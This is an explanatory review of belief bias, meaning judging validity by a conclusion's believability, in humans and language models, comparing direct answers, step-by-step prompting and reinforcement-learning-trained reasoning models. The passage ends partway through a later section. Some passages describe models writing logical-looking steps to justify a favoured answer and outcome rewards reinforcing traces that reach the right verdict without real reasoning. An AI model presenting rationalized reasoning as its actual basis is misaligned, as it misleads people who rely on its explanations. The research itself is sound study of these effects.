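# Belief Bias in Language Models That Write Out Their Reasoning

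## Validity, belief and written reasoning

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logical validity by whether its conclusion is believable. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1920s. Since 2022 researchers have also found it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Two short arguments illustrate the bias. For each, the task is to decide whether the last line must be true if the two lines before it are.

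> Some animals are human beings.
> All animals are tomatoes.
> Therefore some humans are tomatoes.

> All diamonds are gems.
> Some gems are transparent.
> Therefore some diamonds are transparent.

The tomato argument, from *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (Ando, Morishita and colleagues, 2023), is valid. At least one animal is human, and the second premise makes that animal a tomato, so at least one human is a tomato. The facts of biology don't affect whether this conclusion follows. The diamond argument, from *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022), is invalid even though its conclusion is true. The transparent gems in the second premise might all be sapphires, in which case both premises would be true even if no diamond were transparent.

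Each of these arguments is a syllogism, which has two premises and a conclusion about how three categories relate, in sentences built on "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *Deductive Logic I*, a chapter of a university textbook, adds that validity depends only on the argument's form, so replacing "animals", "humans" and "tomatoes" with A, B and C would not affect it. (A few traditional forms are valid only if every category named has at least one member.) To show that an argument is invalid, one describes a situation, however odd, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

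Believability is a property of the conclusion alone. A conclusion is believable if it agrees with what is known about the world and unbelievable if it conflicts with that knowledge (also called "plausible" and "implausible" in some papers). Valid and invalid arguments can each have either kind of conclusion, which gives four combinations. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, built all four from the same few words by rearranging the terms. The table uses "cheap" in place of their "inexpensive".

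| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

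Someone who ignored the premises and judged validity only by whether the conclusion sounds true would get every item right in the top left and bottom right cells and every item wrong in the other two. Those two cells hold the conflict items, which are valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones.

### Belief bias in people

Studies going back to 1928 had reported the bias, but many used poorly worded problems or weak controls. In Evans and colleagues' first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each read four passages written like short news articles, with two premises embedded in each, and said whether a particular conclusion followed. They were told to take everything in the passage as true. When the conclusion was believable, the students accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments, so validity made no difference. When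 it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. Overall, they answered correctly on 92% of the items where logic and belief agreed and 27% of the conflict items.

People often read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", and some invalid arguments would be valid under that reading. The experiment used only "no" and "some" premises, whose terms can be swapped without changing the meaning, so this misreading cannot explain the errors. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, found a milder bias, with 48% and 43% correct on conflict items. The instructions in the second of these stressed that a conclusion counted only if it followed from the passage alone. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that their 157 participants were slower and less accurate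 when validity and believability conflicted.

A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions also have strange premises, such as "No addictive things are cheap". People may reject these arguments because of the premises rather than the conclusion. Evans and colleagues doubted that this was the main cause, because most people who thought aloud on such problems started from the conclusion, and 70% of those who worked forward from the premises correctly accepted the argument.

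Validity also affects acceptance rates more when the conclusion is unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two main explanations. On the "selective scrutiny" account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. On the "misinterpreted necessity" account, people do work through the logic, but the premises of an invalid argument often leave its conclusion open without contradicting it, a difficulty that Evans and colleagues had also considered. People may then feel free to go with their beliefs.

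In the second experiment of the 1983 paper, 16 people thought aloud while solving the problems and another 16 explained nothing. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, although with groups this small only a large difference would have shown up. The size of the bias varied with which parts of the argument people mentioned and in what order. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, those who mentioned only the conclusion sided with belief 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who went from premises to conclusion. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the figures were 73% and 54%, so even those who started with the premises sided with belief more often than not.

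Across the three experiments, 63% of people who wrongly rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion also brought in irrelevant information, compared with 26% of those who accepted such an argument. Evans and colleagues concluded that the spoken explanations were partly a record of how people had reasoned and partly rationalization, a defence of a verdict reached on other grounds.

### The first demonstrations in language models

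Dasgupta and colleagues first demonstrated belief bias in a language model in July 2022. They tested Chinchilla, a model from the AI company DeepMind with 70 billion parameters (numbers learned in training). They wrote new syllogisms on the 1983 pattern to avoid problems that might have appeared in the model's training text. For each argument, they compared the probabilities Chinchilla assigned to two continuations, one saying the argument was valid and one saying it was invalid, without having the model write any text itself. They counted as its answer the continuation whose probability rose more relative to a neutral prompt.

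Chinchilla's verdicts depended almost entirely on whether the conclusion was believable. It accepted about 90% of the arguments with believable conclusions whether or not they were valid, much like the Plymouth students, and rejected most of those with unbelievable conclusions. Validity had a small but statistically detectable effect. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt, with nonsense words in place of real categories, reduced the bias, but a substantial part remained.

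Another test in the same paper showed that the model had some ability to do the logic. When Chinchilla had to pick the valid conclusion for two premises out of all the possible ones, it was right 70 to 80% of the time, where guessing would have given 8%, and believability made very little difference. The bias appeared when the model had to judge a single finished argument, where it did not use that ability.

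In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) extended the work to five models, including versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and gave the same problems to a new sample of people. The people and all five models were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with prior belief. The larger models made fewer errors overall but were not necessarily less biased, and extra training to follow instructions had no consistent effect on the bias. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering helped "in some cases", especially if the prompt contained a worked example of exactly the reasoning required.

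All of these models are several generations old, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The paper's two possible explanations for the bias remain more relevant. A model might copy faulty inferences from the people who wrote its training text. Or it might pick up the bias without copying anyone's mistakes, because most text describes a believable world and leaning towards believable statements helps a model predict that text. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

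### Measuring the bias

To compare models one needs a single number. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, define the content effect, or CE, from the accuracy in each of the four cells:

CE = ½ × [(valid believable − valid unbelievable) + (invalid unbelievable − invalid believable)]

Each bracket is the accuracy on items where belief helps minus the accuracy on conflict items of the same validity. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was one of the models tested on syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. When it answered directly, it got 100% of the valid believable items right and 60.92% of the valid unbelievable ones, a gap of 39.08 points. It got 98.04% of the invalid unbelievable items right and 67.50% of the invalid believable ones, a gap of 30.54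 points. Half the sum of the two gaps is 34.81 points, so the CE is 0.348.

CE can be read more simply as how much more often the model answers "valid" when the conclusion is believable, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. This is because a model gets an invalid argument right exactly when it does not answer "valid". The table applies the formula to Qwen2.5-32B, to the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, and to two imaginary reasoners.

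| Accuracy (%) | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by belief alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Answers "valid" every time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Students, 1983 | 92 | 46 | 8 | 92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.35 |

A reasoner that always answers "valid" has no belief bias but can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones, so CE means little without accuracy. CE ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value would mean that the model is biased against its beliefs, for instance by rejecting arguments more often when their conclusions are true.

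High accuracy also limits how large CE can be. If a model averages 95% over the four cells, its CE cannot exceed 0.10, even if all its errors fall on conflict items. Part of any drop in CE may therefore come from the model getting more problems right. For a very accurate model, checking whether the few remaining errors cluster on the conflict items is more informative than CE.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper from a public competition on syllogisms, uses the term differently. The content effect it describes also counts the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments. The reasoner that always answers "valid" would score badly on that measure but get a perfect score of zero on the signed measure, so the competition's figures can't be compared with those in the table.

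### Direct answers, step-by-step prompting and reasoning models

The Chinchilla and Qwen figures above are all for direct answers, in which the model gives its verdict first. Any weighing of the premises and conclusion therefore has to happen inside the network before the first word is produced.

Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, asks a language model to write its reasoning before its answer, without changing the model itself. The model computes each new word from all the text so far, including its own, so if it writes a correct analysis of the premises, its verdict depends partly on that analysis. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical prompt for syllogisms, with instructions to reason step by step, analyse each premise carefully, and "ignore the meaning, realism, or plausibility of the statements".

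A reasoning model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Its developer has trained it to do this, largely through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's developer guide as of November 2026, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens (words or word fragments) to tens of thousands, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

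Two details in the guide limit how researchers can measure belief bias in current systems. OpenAI's interface does not show the raw trace, so outsiders cannot check what it contains. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, also rejects the effort setting "none", so researchers cannot switch its reasoning off to get a direct answer for comparison. They have to compare low effort with high, or work with other models.

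There is good reason to expect written reasoning to reduce belief bias. Chinchilla could often find the valid conclusion when the task made it look for one, and the students who worked forward from the premises were less biased than those who started from the conclusion. But a model has the same beliefs whether it writes out its reasoning or answers at once, and it can write reasoning to fit the answer it already favours. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes cases in which a model prompted to reason step by step writes logical-looking steps to justify a believable conclusion that the premises do not support. Does writing out its reasoning before answering make a model's verdict independent of what it believes about the conclusion?

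## What step-by-step prompting changes

A step-by-step prompt asks a model to get from the premises to its verdict in writing. One sample item from the experiments of Bertolazzi and colleagues is a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion:

> All canines are cats.
> All canines are dogs.
> Therefore some dogs are cats.

A correct chain of reasoning for it could go like this:

1. Take any canine.
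2. The first premise makes it a cat.
3. The second premise makes the same animal a dog.
4. So there is at least one animal that is both a dog and a cat.
5. That is all the conclusion claims, so the argument is valid.

Step 1 assumes that canines exist, as the experiment does for every category. None of the steps depends on whether real dogs are cats. By step 4 the model has written the conclusion in slightly different words, so the verdict should be easy.

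An invalid argument with a believable conclusion needs a different kind of reasoning. In another sample item, the premises are that no dogs are cats and no canines are cats, and the conclusion is that some dogs are canines. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. To reject the argument properly, the model has to describe a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, which means writing, for the sake of argument, that no dog is a canine.

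The prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will write either chain. The model might start by writing that canines are not cats and reject the argument for that reason.

### Ten models with and without written reasoning

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested how much the prompt helps. Each premise can take any of the four syllogistic forms, and the terms can appear in four arrangements, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pairs of premises. At least one conclusion follows from 27 of these pairs, and none follows from the other 37. The researchers wrote 20 arguments for each pair, using ten sets of related words such as "labradors, dogs, canines". Of the resulting 1,280 arguments, half had true conclusions and about 42% were valid. The researchers kept 70% as training material for their experiments on the models' internal representations and scored the models on the remaining 384.

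The ten open-weight models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Seven came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and three from Google's Gemma 3 family. The direct prompt told the model to reply only with "valid" or "invalid". The other prompt began "Think step by step and reason before answering". Neither told the model to ignore whether the statements were true.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for direct answers and the second is for step-by-step prompting.

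| Model | CE | Accuracy, all items (%) | Valid, unbelievable (%) | Invalid, believable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 → 0.147 | 75.7 → 89.7 | 28.7 → 71.3 | 80.8 → 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 → 0.072 | 77.5 → 94.8 | 32.2 → 93.1 | 86.7 → 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 → 0.095 | 81.6 → 94.6 | 60.9 → 93.1 | 67.5 → 86.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 → 0.104 | 81.0 → 89.3 | 72.4 → 85.5 | 68.3 → 82.6 |
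| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 → −0.006 | 86.7 → 94.7 | 83.9 → 100 | 76.7 → 90.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 → 0.021 | 87.3 → 97.5 | 74.7 → 98.9 | 81.7 → 94.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 → 0.003 | 80.6 → 97.9 | 64.4 → 100 | 77.5 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 → 0.014 | 86.0 → 96.3 | 70.1 → 95.4 | 80.0 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 → 0.017 | 86.5 → 98.5 | 60.9 → 97.7 | 90.8 → 97.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 → 0.064 | 90.9 → 95.6 | 89.7 → 87.4 | 85.8 → 97.5 |

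With direct answers, CE averaged 0.23 and ranged from 0.063 to 0.418. With written reasoning, it averaged 0.05 and ranged from −0.006 to 0.147. The difference was statistically significant across the ten models (p < 0.01).

Accuracy improved mostly on the conflict items, where the average across the ten models rose from 72% to 92%. On the items where logic and belief agree, it rose from 95% to 98%, with little room to go higher. The largest gains were on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Qwen2.5-14B accepted only a third of these when it answered at once and 93% after reasoning.

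The four Qwen3 models are reasoning models, so their results reflect their training as well as the prompt. The researchers also told these models to keep their thinking concise, to save computing time. The six Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models are ordinary chat models without reasoning training, so they give a cleaner test of prompting. Their average CE fell from 0.28 to 0.07.

The result does not depend on one particular wording. Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote two more versions of each prompt and ran a regression on 57 combinations of model and wording. CE was about 0.19 higher with direct prompts than with step-by-step prompts (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.22), after adjusting for how similarly each model represents validity and plausibility internally.

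### Where the prompt helped less

Qwen3-32B had the lowest CE of any model when it answered directly, and its CE was the same when it wrote out its reasoning. Its overall accuracy still improved, because it accepted far fewer invalid arguments with believable conclusions. It got no better at accepting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. With reasoning, it judged about two fewer of these 87 arguments correctly on the main prompt, and its average accuracy over the three wordings was 88.9% either way.

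Qwen2.5-7B improved a great deal but started from a very low level. After reasoning, it still rejected 29% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 4% of those with believable conclusions.

Under two of the three wordings that asked for reasoning, the same model answered most items without writing any, so Bertolazzi and colleagues left those runs out of their regression. Removing the main wording's score from the published three-wording averages gives the model's mean score on the other two. Its accuracy there was about 68%, below the 75% it reached when prompted to answer directly, and it accepted only about 16% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Asking for reasoning didn't help this model when it wrote none, so the benefit seems to come from the written reasoning itself, although this is one small model and the wording changed at the same time.

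Qwen3-4B also skipped its reasoning under one wording, and its excellent scores on the main prompt need some caution. The test included 120 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 120 gives the published 95.51%. That figure matches 85 out of 89. The score for the other 102 invalid arguments matches 74 out of 77. The scoring seems to have dropped about a quarter of the model's answers to invalid arguments, perhaps because they contained no readable verdict. If the model failed to give a verdict more often on the hard items, its true accuracy would be lower.

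### A less favourable comparison

By contrast, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* states in its abstract that the bias persists even when models explain their reasoning step by step. The paper mainly proposes a way to reduce the bias by altering a model's internal activity, and it includes step-by-step prompting as a rival method.

Its experiments used six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 2,780 English syllogisms, built from 24 logical forms. The paper reports a single score, "bias-penalised accuracy", which is accuracy multiplied by (1 − bias), where bias is the gap in accuracy between items where logic and belief agree and items where they conflict. This gap equals the absolute value of CE when the four cells are the same size, as they roughly were. Qwen2.5-32B in the table above had a direct-answer accuracy of 81.6% and a CE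 of 0.348, so it would score 81.6 × 0.652 = 53.2. A perfect reasoner scores 100 and one that judges by belief alone scores 0. Random guessing scores 50, because a guesser is right half the time and has no bias.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 |
| Ministral-14B | 63.9 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3 | 83.1 |
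| Gemma-3-12B | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| **Average** | **58.1** | **72.0** |

Step-by-step prompting raised every model's score in English. The paper's pessimistic conclusion comes partly from comparing this method with altering the models' internal activity, which brought the average to 97.0. But the average of 72.0 with step-by-step prompting is still poor. The same formula gives an average of 89.8 after written reasoning for the ten models tested by Bertolazzi and colleagues.

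Most of that difference comes from which models each group tested. Three models appear in both papers, which makes a closer comparison possible.

| Model | Bertolazzi and colleagues | *Abstract Activation Spaces* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 → 76.5 | 50.8 → 81.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.5 → 94.1 | 79.4 → 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.1 → 96.8 | 72.3 → 83.1 |

On these three models the averages after reasoning are 89.1 and 83.9, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 5. The other three models in *Abstract Activation Spaces* average only 60.1. Mistral-7B lowers that average the most. It scored well below chance before reasoning, and its score hardly changed afterwards.

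The smaller remaining gap needs another explanation, because the results agree closely for Qwen2.5-7B but differ by almost 14 points for Qwen3-14B. The instruction about plausibility can't be the reason. The prompt in *Abstract Activation Spaces* included an explicit instruction to ignore whether the statements were realistic, which should have reduced the models' bias, while Bertolazzi and colleagues gave no such instruction.

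A length limit is a more plausible explanation. The prompt also included the instruction "be concise and conclude within a few sentences", and the software stopped models after 512 tokens. A chain like the one about canines fits easily within that limit, and a chat model such as Qwen2.5-7B would rarely reach it. But Qwen3-14B is a reasoning model, and the limit could easily cut it off before it reached a verdict. The scoring program first looked for phrases that announce a verdict, such as "the syllogism is valid". If it found none, it searched the last 200 characters for either verdict. In an unfinished trace, that search could pick up a verdict mentioned only as a possibility.

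Another difference is that Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B with the developer's recommended settings, which add some randomness to the choice of each word, whereas the other experiment always took the most probable next word. A rerun of Qwen3-14B with a longer limit would show how much of the gap is due to truncation. The limit is much less likely to explain the weak results for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are ordinary chat models, and it doesn't obviously explain the seven-point gap on Gemma-3-12B. The two papers also used different sets of syllogisms, and one set may be harder.

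*Abstract Activation Spaces* reports step-by-step results in languages other than English for only three of its models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Step-by-step prompting raised their average score from 38.9 to 50.1 in French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, but only from 49.9 to 52.9 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Scores this close to 50 are hard to interpret because a model that barely understood the question and guessed would score about the same. The bias nearly disappeared in the ten-model experiment, but that result is only for English.

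### When the prompt includes worked examples

Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tried four prompts on syllogisms from the SemEval competition. Two asked for a one-word answer and two asked for reasoning first, and each pair had one prompt with solved examples and one without. The figures below are content effects in percentage points on the competition's own scale. They are not comparable with the CE values above, but lower is still better.

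| Model | No examples: one word → reasoning | With examples: one word → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.9 → 5.1 | 11.4 → 5.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.7 → 4.8 | 6.9 → 11.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.5 → 5.9 | 3.8 → 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7 → 19.9 | 18.6 → 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.7 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 18.9 |

Reasoning lowered the content effect in only three of the ten comparisons. This looks like the worst result for step-by-step prompting so far, but it doesn't deserve much weight because each figure comes from just 200 arguments, or about 50 per cell, so one changed answer moves a cell's accuracy by two points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* also warns that data and metrics of this kind may not reliably separate a real content effect from statistical noise.

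The scoring may also have penalised long answers. When the program could not find a verdict, it recorded "invalid", so each unreadable answer to a valid argument counted as an error. Such errors can raise the content effect even in a model with no belief bias, because the competition's scale includes the gap between valid and invalid arguments. This may have happened with GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy dropped from 79% to 65.5% when the prompt asked for reasoning. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models also reason before answering whatever the prompt, so for them the table does not compare reasoning with no reasoning.

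A model could get all six solved examples in the prompt with worked reasoning right just by judging whether the conclusion sounded true. The three valid examples concluded that all cats are animals, that all pegasi fly and that all athletes exercise. The three invalid ones concluded that all doctors are lawyers, that all cats are dogs and that some penguins can fly. The examples for one-word answers did include a believable conclusion that does not follow, that some senators are corrupt. This difference could explain why both Llama models, made by Meta, became more biased when their examples came with reasoning. Akinfaderin and Diallo similarly suggest that minimal instructions may keep a model from anchoring on the content of the examples.

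Their results for Qwen3-32B also differ from those of Bertolazzi and colleagues, who found no change in the model's content effect. Here, reasoning reduced the effect with both kinds of prompt and raised accuracy by at least 7.5 points. The two findings may be compatible, because the competition's scale gives better scores for a more even balance between valid and invalid arguments.

### The first studies, in 2024

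Earlier work gave little reason to expect so large an effect. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that written reasoning helped only in some cases, and two other studies from that year reported large errors in models that explained their answers. Both of those studies used much weaker models, and neither included the comparison needed to measure the effect of the reasoning.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 790 problems in English and Japanese. The models had to say whether the premises implied the conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. Answering directly in English, GPT-4 got 76% of the problems right when every sentence agreed with common sense and 62% when at least one did not. Adding three solved examples that used letters instead of real categories raised these scores to 83% and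 67%, but the gap stayed about the same.

The researchers then had the models explain their reasoning on 90 problems. GPT-4 got 78% right when it only explained its reasoning, and 83% when it first translated each sentence into logical notation. GPT-3.5 fell from 59% to 52%. GPT-4 translated 87 of the 90 English problems into logic correctly, so most of its mistakes must have come later in its reasoning. It did worse when translating into the language of sets, where it interpreted "All animals are tomatoes" to mean that animals and tomatoes are the same set, rather than that animals are a subset of tomatoes.

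These figures do not show whether the explanations reduced belief bias, because Ozeki and colleagues did not split the 90 problems by believability or report direct answers to the same problems. They tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for the larger set but chose another wording that worked better. However, the step-by-step prompt also required an exact one-word answer, and they capped answers on this task at 10 tokens in the experiment. If the cap also applied to the trial, the model had no room to write out its reasoning.

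*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) tested twelve versions of the Pythia and LLaMA models, all with step-by-step prompts. Each model had to choose from eight possible conclusions or answer "nothing follows", rather than judge a finished argument. When the premises had a valid conclusion, ten of the twelve did worse if that conclusion was unbelievable, although not all of the differences were statistically significant. LLaMA-3 8B found a correct conclusion 71% of the time when it was believable and 53% of the time when it was not. The largest model tuned to follow instructions, LLaMA-3 70B, showed a small difference in the opposite direction, with 54% for believable conclusions and 57% for unbelievable ones.

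The models also usually failed to recognise when no conclusion followed from the premises. LLaMA-3 8B answered "nothing follows" on fewer than 1% of the premise pairs where that was correct, and the best model did so on 32.5%, compared with about 41% for people in earlier studies. Most of LLaMA-3 8B's errors matched a rule of thumb that psychologists call the atmosphere effect, in which a reasoner picks a conclusion whose form resembles that of the premises. If one premise contains "some", for instance, the conclusion does too. A model that follows this rule will nearly always offer a conclusion, whether or not one is valid.

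The experiment limited each chain of reasoning to 50 or 70 tokens. The five steps on canines and cats are about that long, and they check only one conclusion, with no room for a false start. The models in this experiment had to weigh eight conclusions in the same space. The study showed that belief bias can persist after a short piece of written reasoning, but it had no direct answers for comparison, so it could not measure how much bias the reasoning removed.

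## What training models to reason changes

Training a model to reason changes the model itself, which a step-by-step prompt does not. Developers use this training to improve results in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so any reduction in belief bias would be a side effect.

### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, so researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the program can extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. It repeats four steps:

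1. The model writes several reasoning traces for the same problem, each ending in an answer. Some randomness in its choice of words makes the traces differ.
2. The program scores each trace, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the words in above-average traces become more probable and the words in below-average traces become less probable.

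The comparison in step 3 gives each trace a number called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of all scores in the group) / (standard deviation of the scores in the group)

Here r_i is the score of trace i. Training makes a trace more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Some older algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

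Suppose the problem is to judge the argument "All roses are flowers. All flowers are plants. Therefore all roses are plants." The model writes four traces, and two reach the correct verdict. The mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| What the trace does | Verdict | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives the conclusion from the premises | valid | 1 | +1 |
| Notes that roses really are plants and stops there | valid | 1 | +1 |
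| Mixes up the two premises | invalid | 0 | −1 |
| Follows the premises but loses track at the end | invalid | 0 | −1 |

The second trace ignores the logic, but the algorithm reinforces it exactly as much as the first.

On the tomato argument from the first section, which is valid but has an absurd conclusion, a trace that relies on belief would instead reach the wrong verdict and score 0. If only one of the four traces judged the argument correctly, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct trace would get an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so the update would work against the bias. If all four traces got the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that problem. The effect on belief bias therefore depends partly on how often logic and belief lead to different verdicts in the training problems.

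*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek applied the method. DeepSeek first ran GRPO directly on its base model, V3, scoring outputs for accuracy and for whether the reasoning and the answer were in the right format. As training went on, the resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote longer traces and began to reconsider what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait". Its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched language.

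For R1 itself, DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of example traces and then ran GRPO again. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and trained a fresh copy of V3 on all of them. It then ran a final round of reinforcement learning, using fixed rules to score answers to maths, code and logic problems. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how many of those problems, if any, were arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

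### Reasons to expect less bias

On many of these problems, a model earns reward by working from what the question states. A word problem might give an absurd price for a loaf of bread, and the model has to use that price to get the right answer. Similarly, to recognize that an argument with an unbelievable conclusion is valid, the model has to work from the stated premises.

Practice of this kind can carry over to other tasks. For *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for correct formatting. Training on logic problems raised its score on graph problems from 19.8% to 28.9% and on "cognition" puzzles from 11.6% to 24.9%, while its score on games fell slightly. None of these tests set logic against belief,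 but Marjanović and colleagues studied a related conflict in R1. When a prompt contradicted what R1 had learned in training, the model typically noted the contradiction in its trace and then answered according to the prompt.

The training also encourages models to check their work. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a paper on the American law school admission test, rewarding models only for correct outcomes was enough to make them backtrack, question themselves and search for alternative solutions. These habits should help most with invalid arguments that have believable conclusions, where the model has to look for a counterexample.

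Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured how often models consider alternatives and correct themselves. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 small models, some trained to reason and some not. The reasoning models considered alternatives in 22–52% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4–18% for the others. The reasoning models corrected themselves in 21–55%, compared with 3–15%.

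Reinforcement learning might also help a model use logical abilities it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares reasoning models with their base models and concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use its existing mechanisms. Chinchilla, for instance, had some logical ability that it didn't use when judging finished arguments.

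### Reasons to expect no change

The scoring program in the roses example checks only the final verdict, so a model can get full marks even if its reasoning has little to do with its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states this concern in its title.

One remedy is to score the reasoning as well. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a training method in which the model tries to prove a statement along one path and its negation along another. A program checks the two formal proofs and whether each path's reasoning, proof and decision agree. A trace that only noted that roses are plants would lose marks for lacking a proof. But the program doesn't check every sentence the model writes in ordinary language.

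The training problems may also do little to teach the model to separate logic from belief. Most valid arguments in textbooks, proofs and everyday writing start from true premises, so their conclusions are true. On such material, a model that favours believable answers is usually right. Reinforcement learning corrects only habits that lower the model's reward, and this one would lower it only on problems where validity and believability conflict.

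More checking doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In text-only tests by Nyandwi and colleagues, responses that considered alternatives were only about one percentage point more likely to be correct than responses that did not. When GPT-4o found at least one flaw in a response's reasoning, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time on a set of maths problems, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. For such responses on LogiQA2, a logic test, the reasoning models did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. These are correlations in models with at most 9 billion parameters, and hard problems could cause both the hesitation and the errors.

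Results on other cognitive biases are also discouraging. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models from four families on 30 decision scenarios covering six biases, including anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned earlier. On a scale where 0 means an irrelevant detail had no effect and 1 is the maximum, the reasoning models were 0.031 more biased on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, which includes zero, so the study found no reliable difference.

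That result may not carry over to syllogisms. A program can't check the answer to a decision about budgets or staffing, so such decisions resemble the training problems much less than questions about validity do. Also, only one of the six biases, anchoring, pushed the models in the same direction as people, so there was little human-like bias for reasoning to remove.

### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

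In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested belief bias directly in 14 models from eight organisations. The models ranged from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters and included both reasoning models and ordinary chat models.

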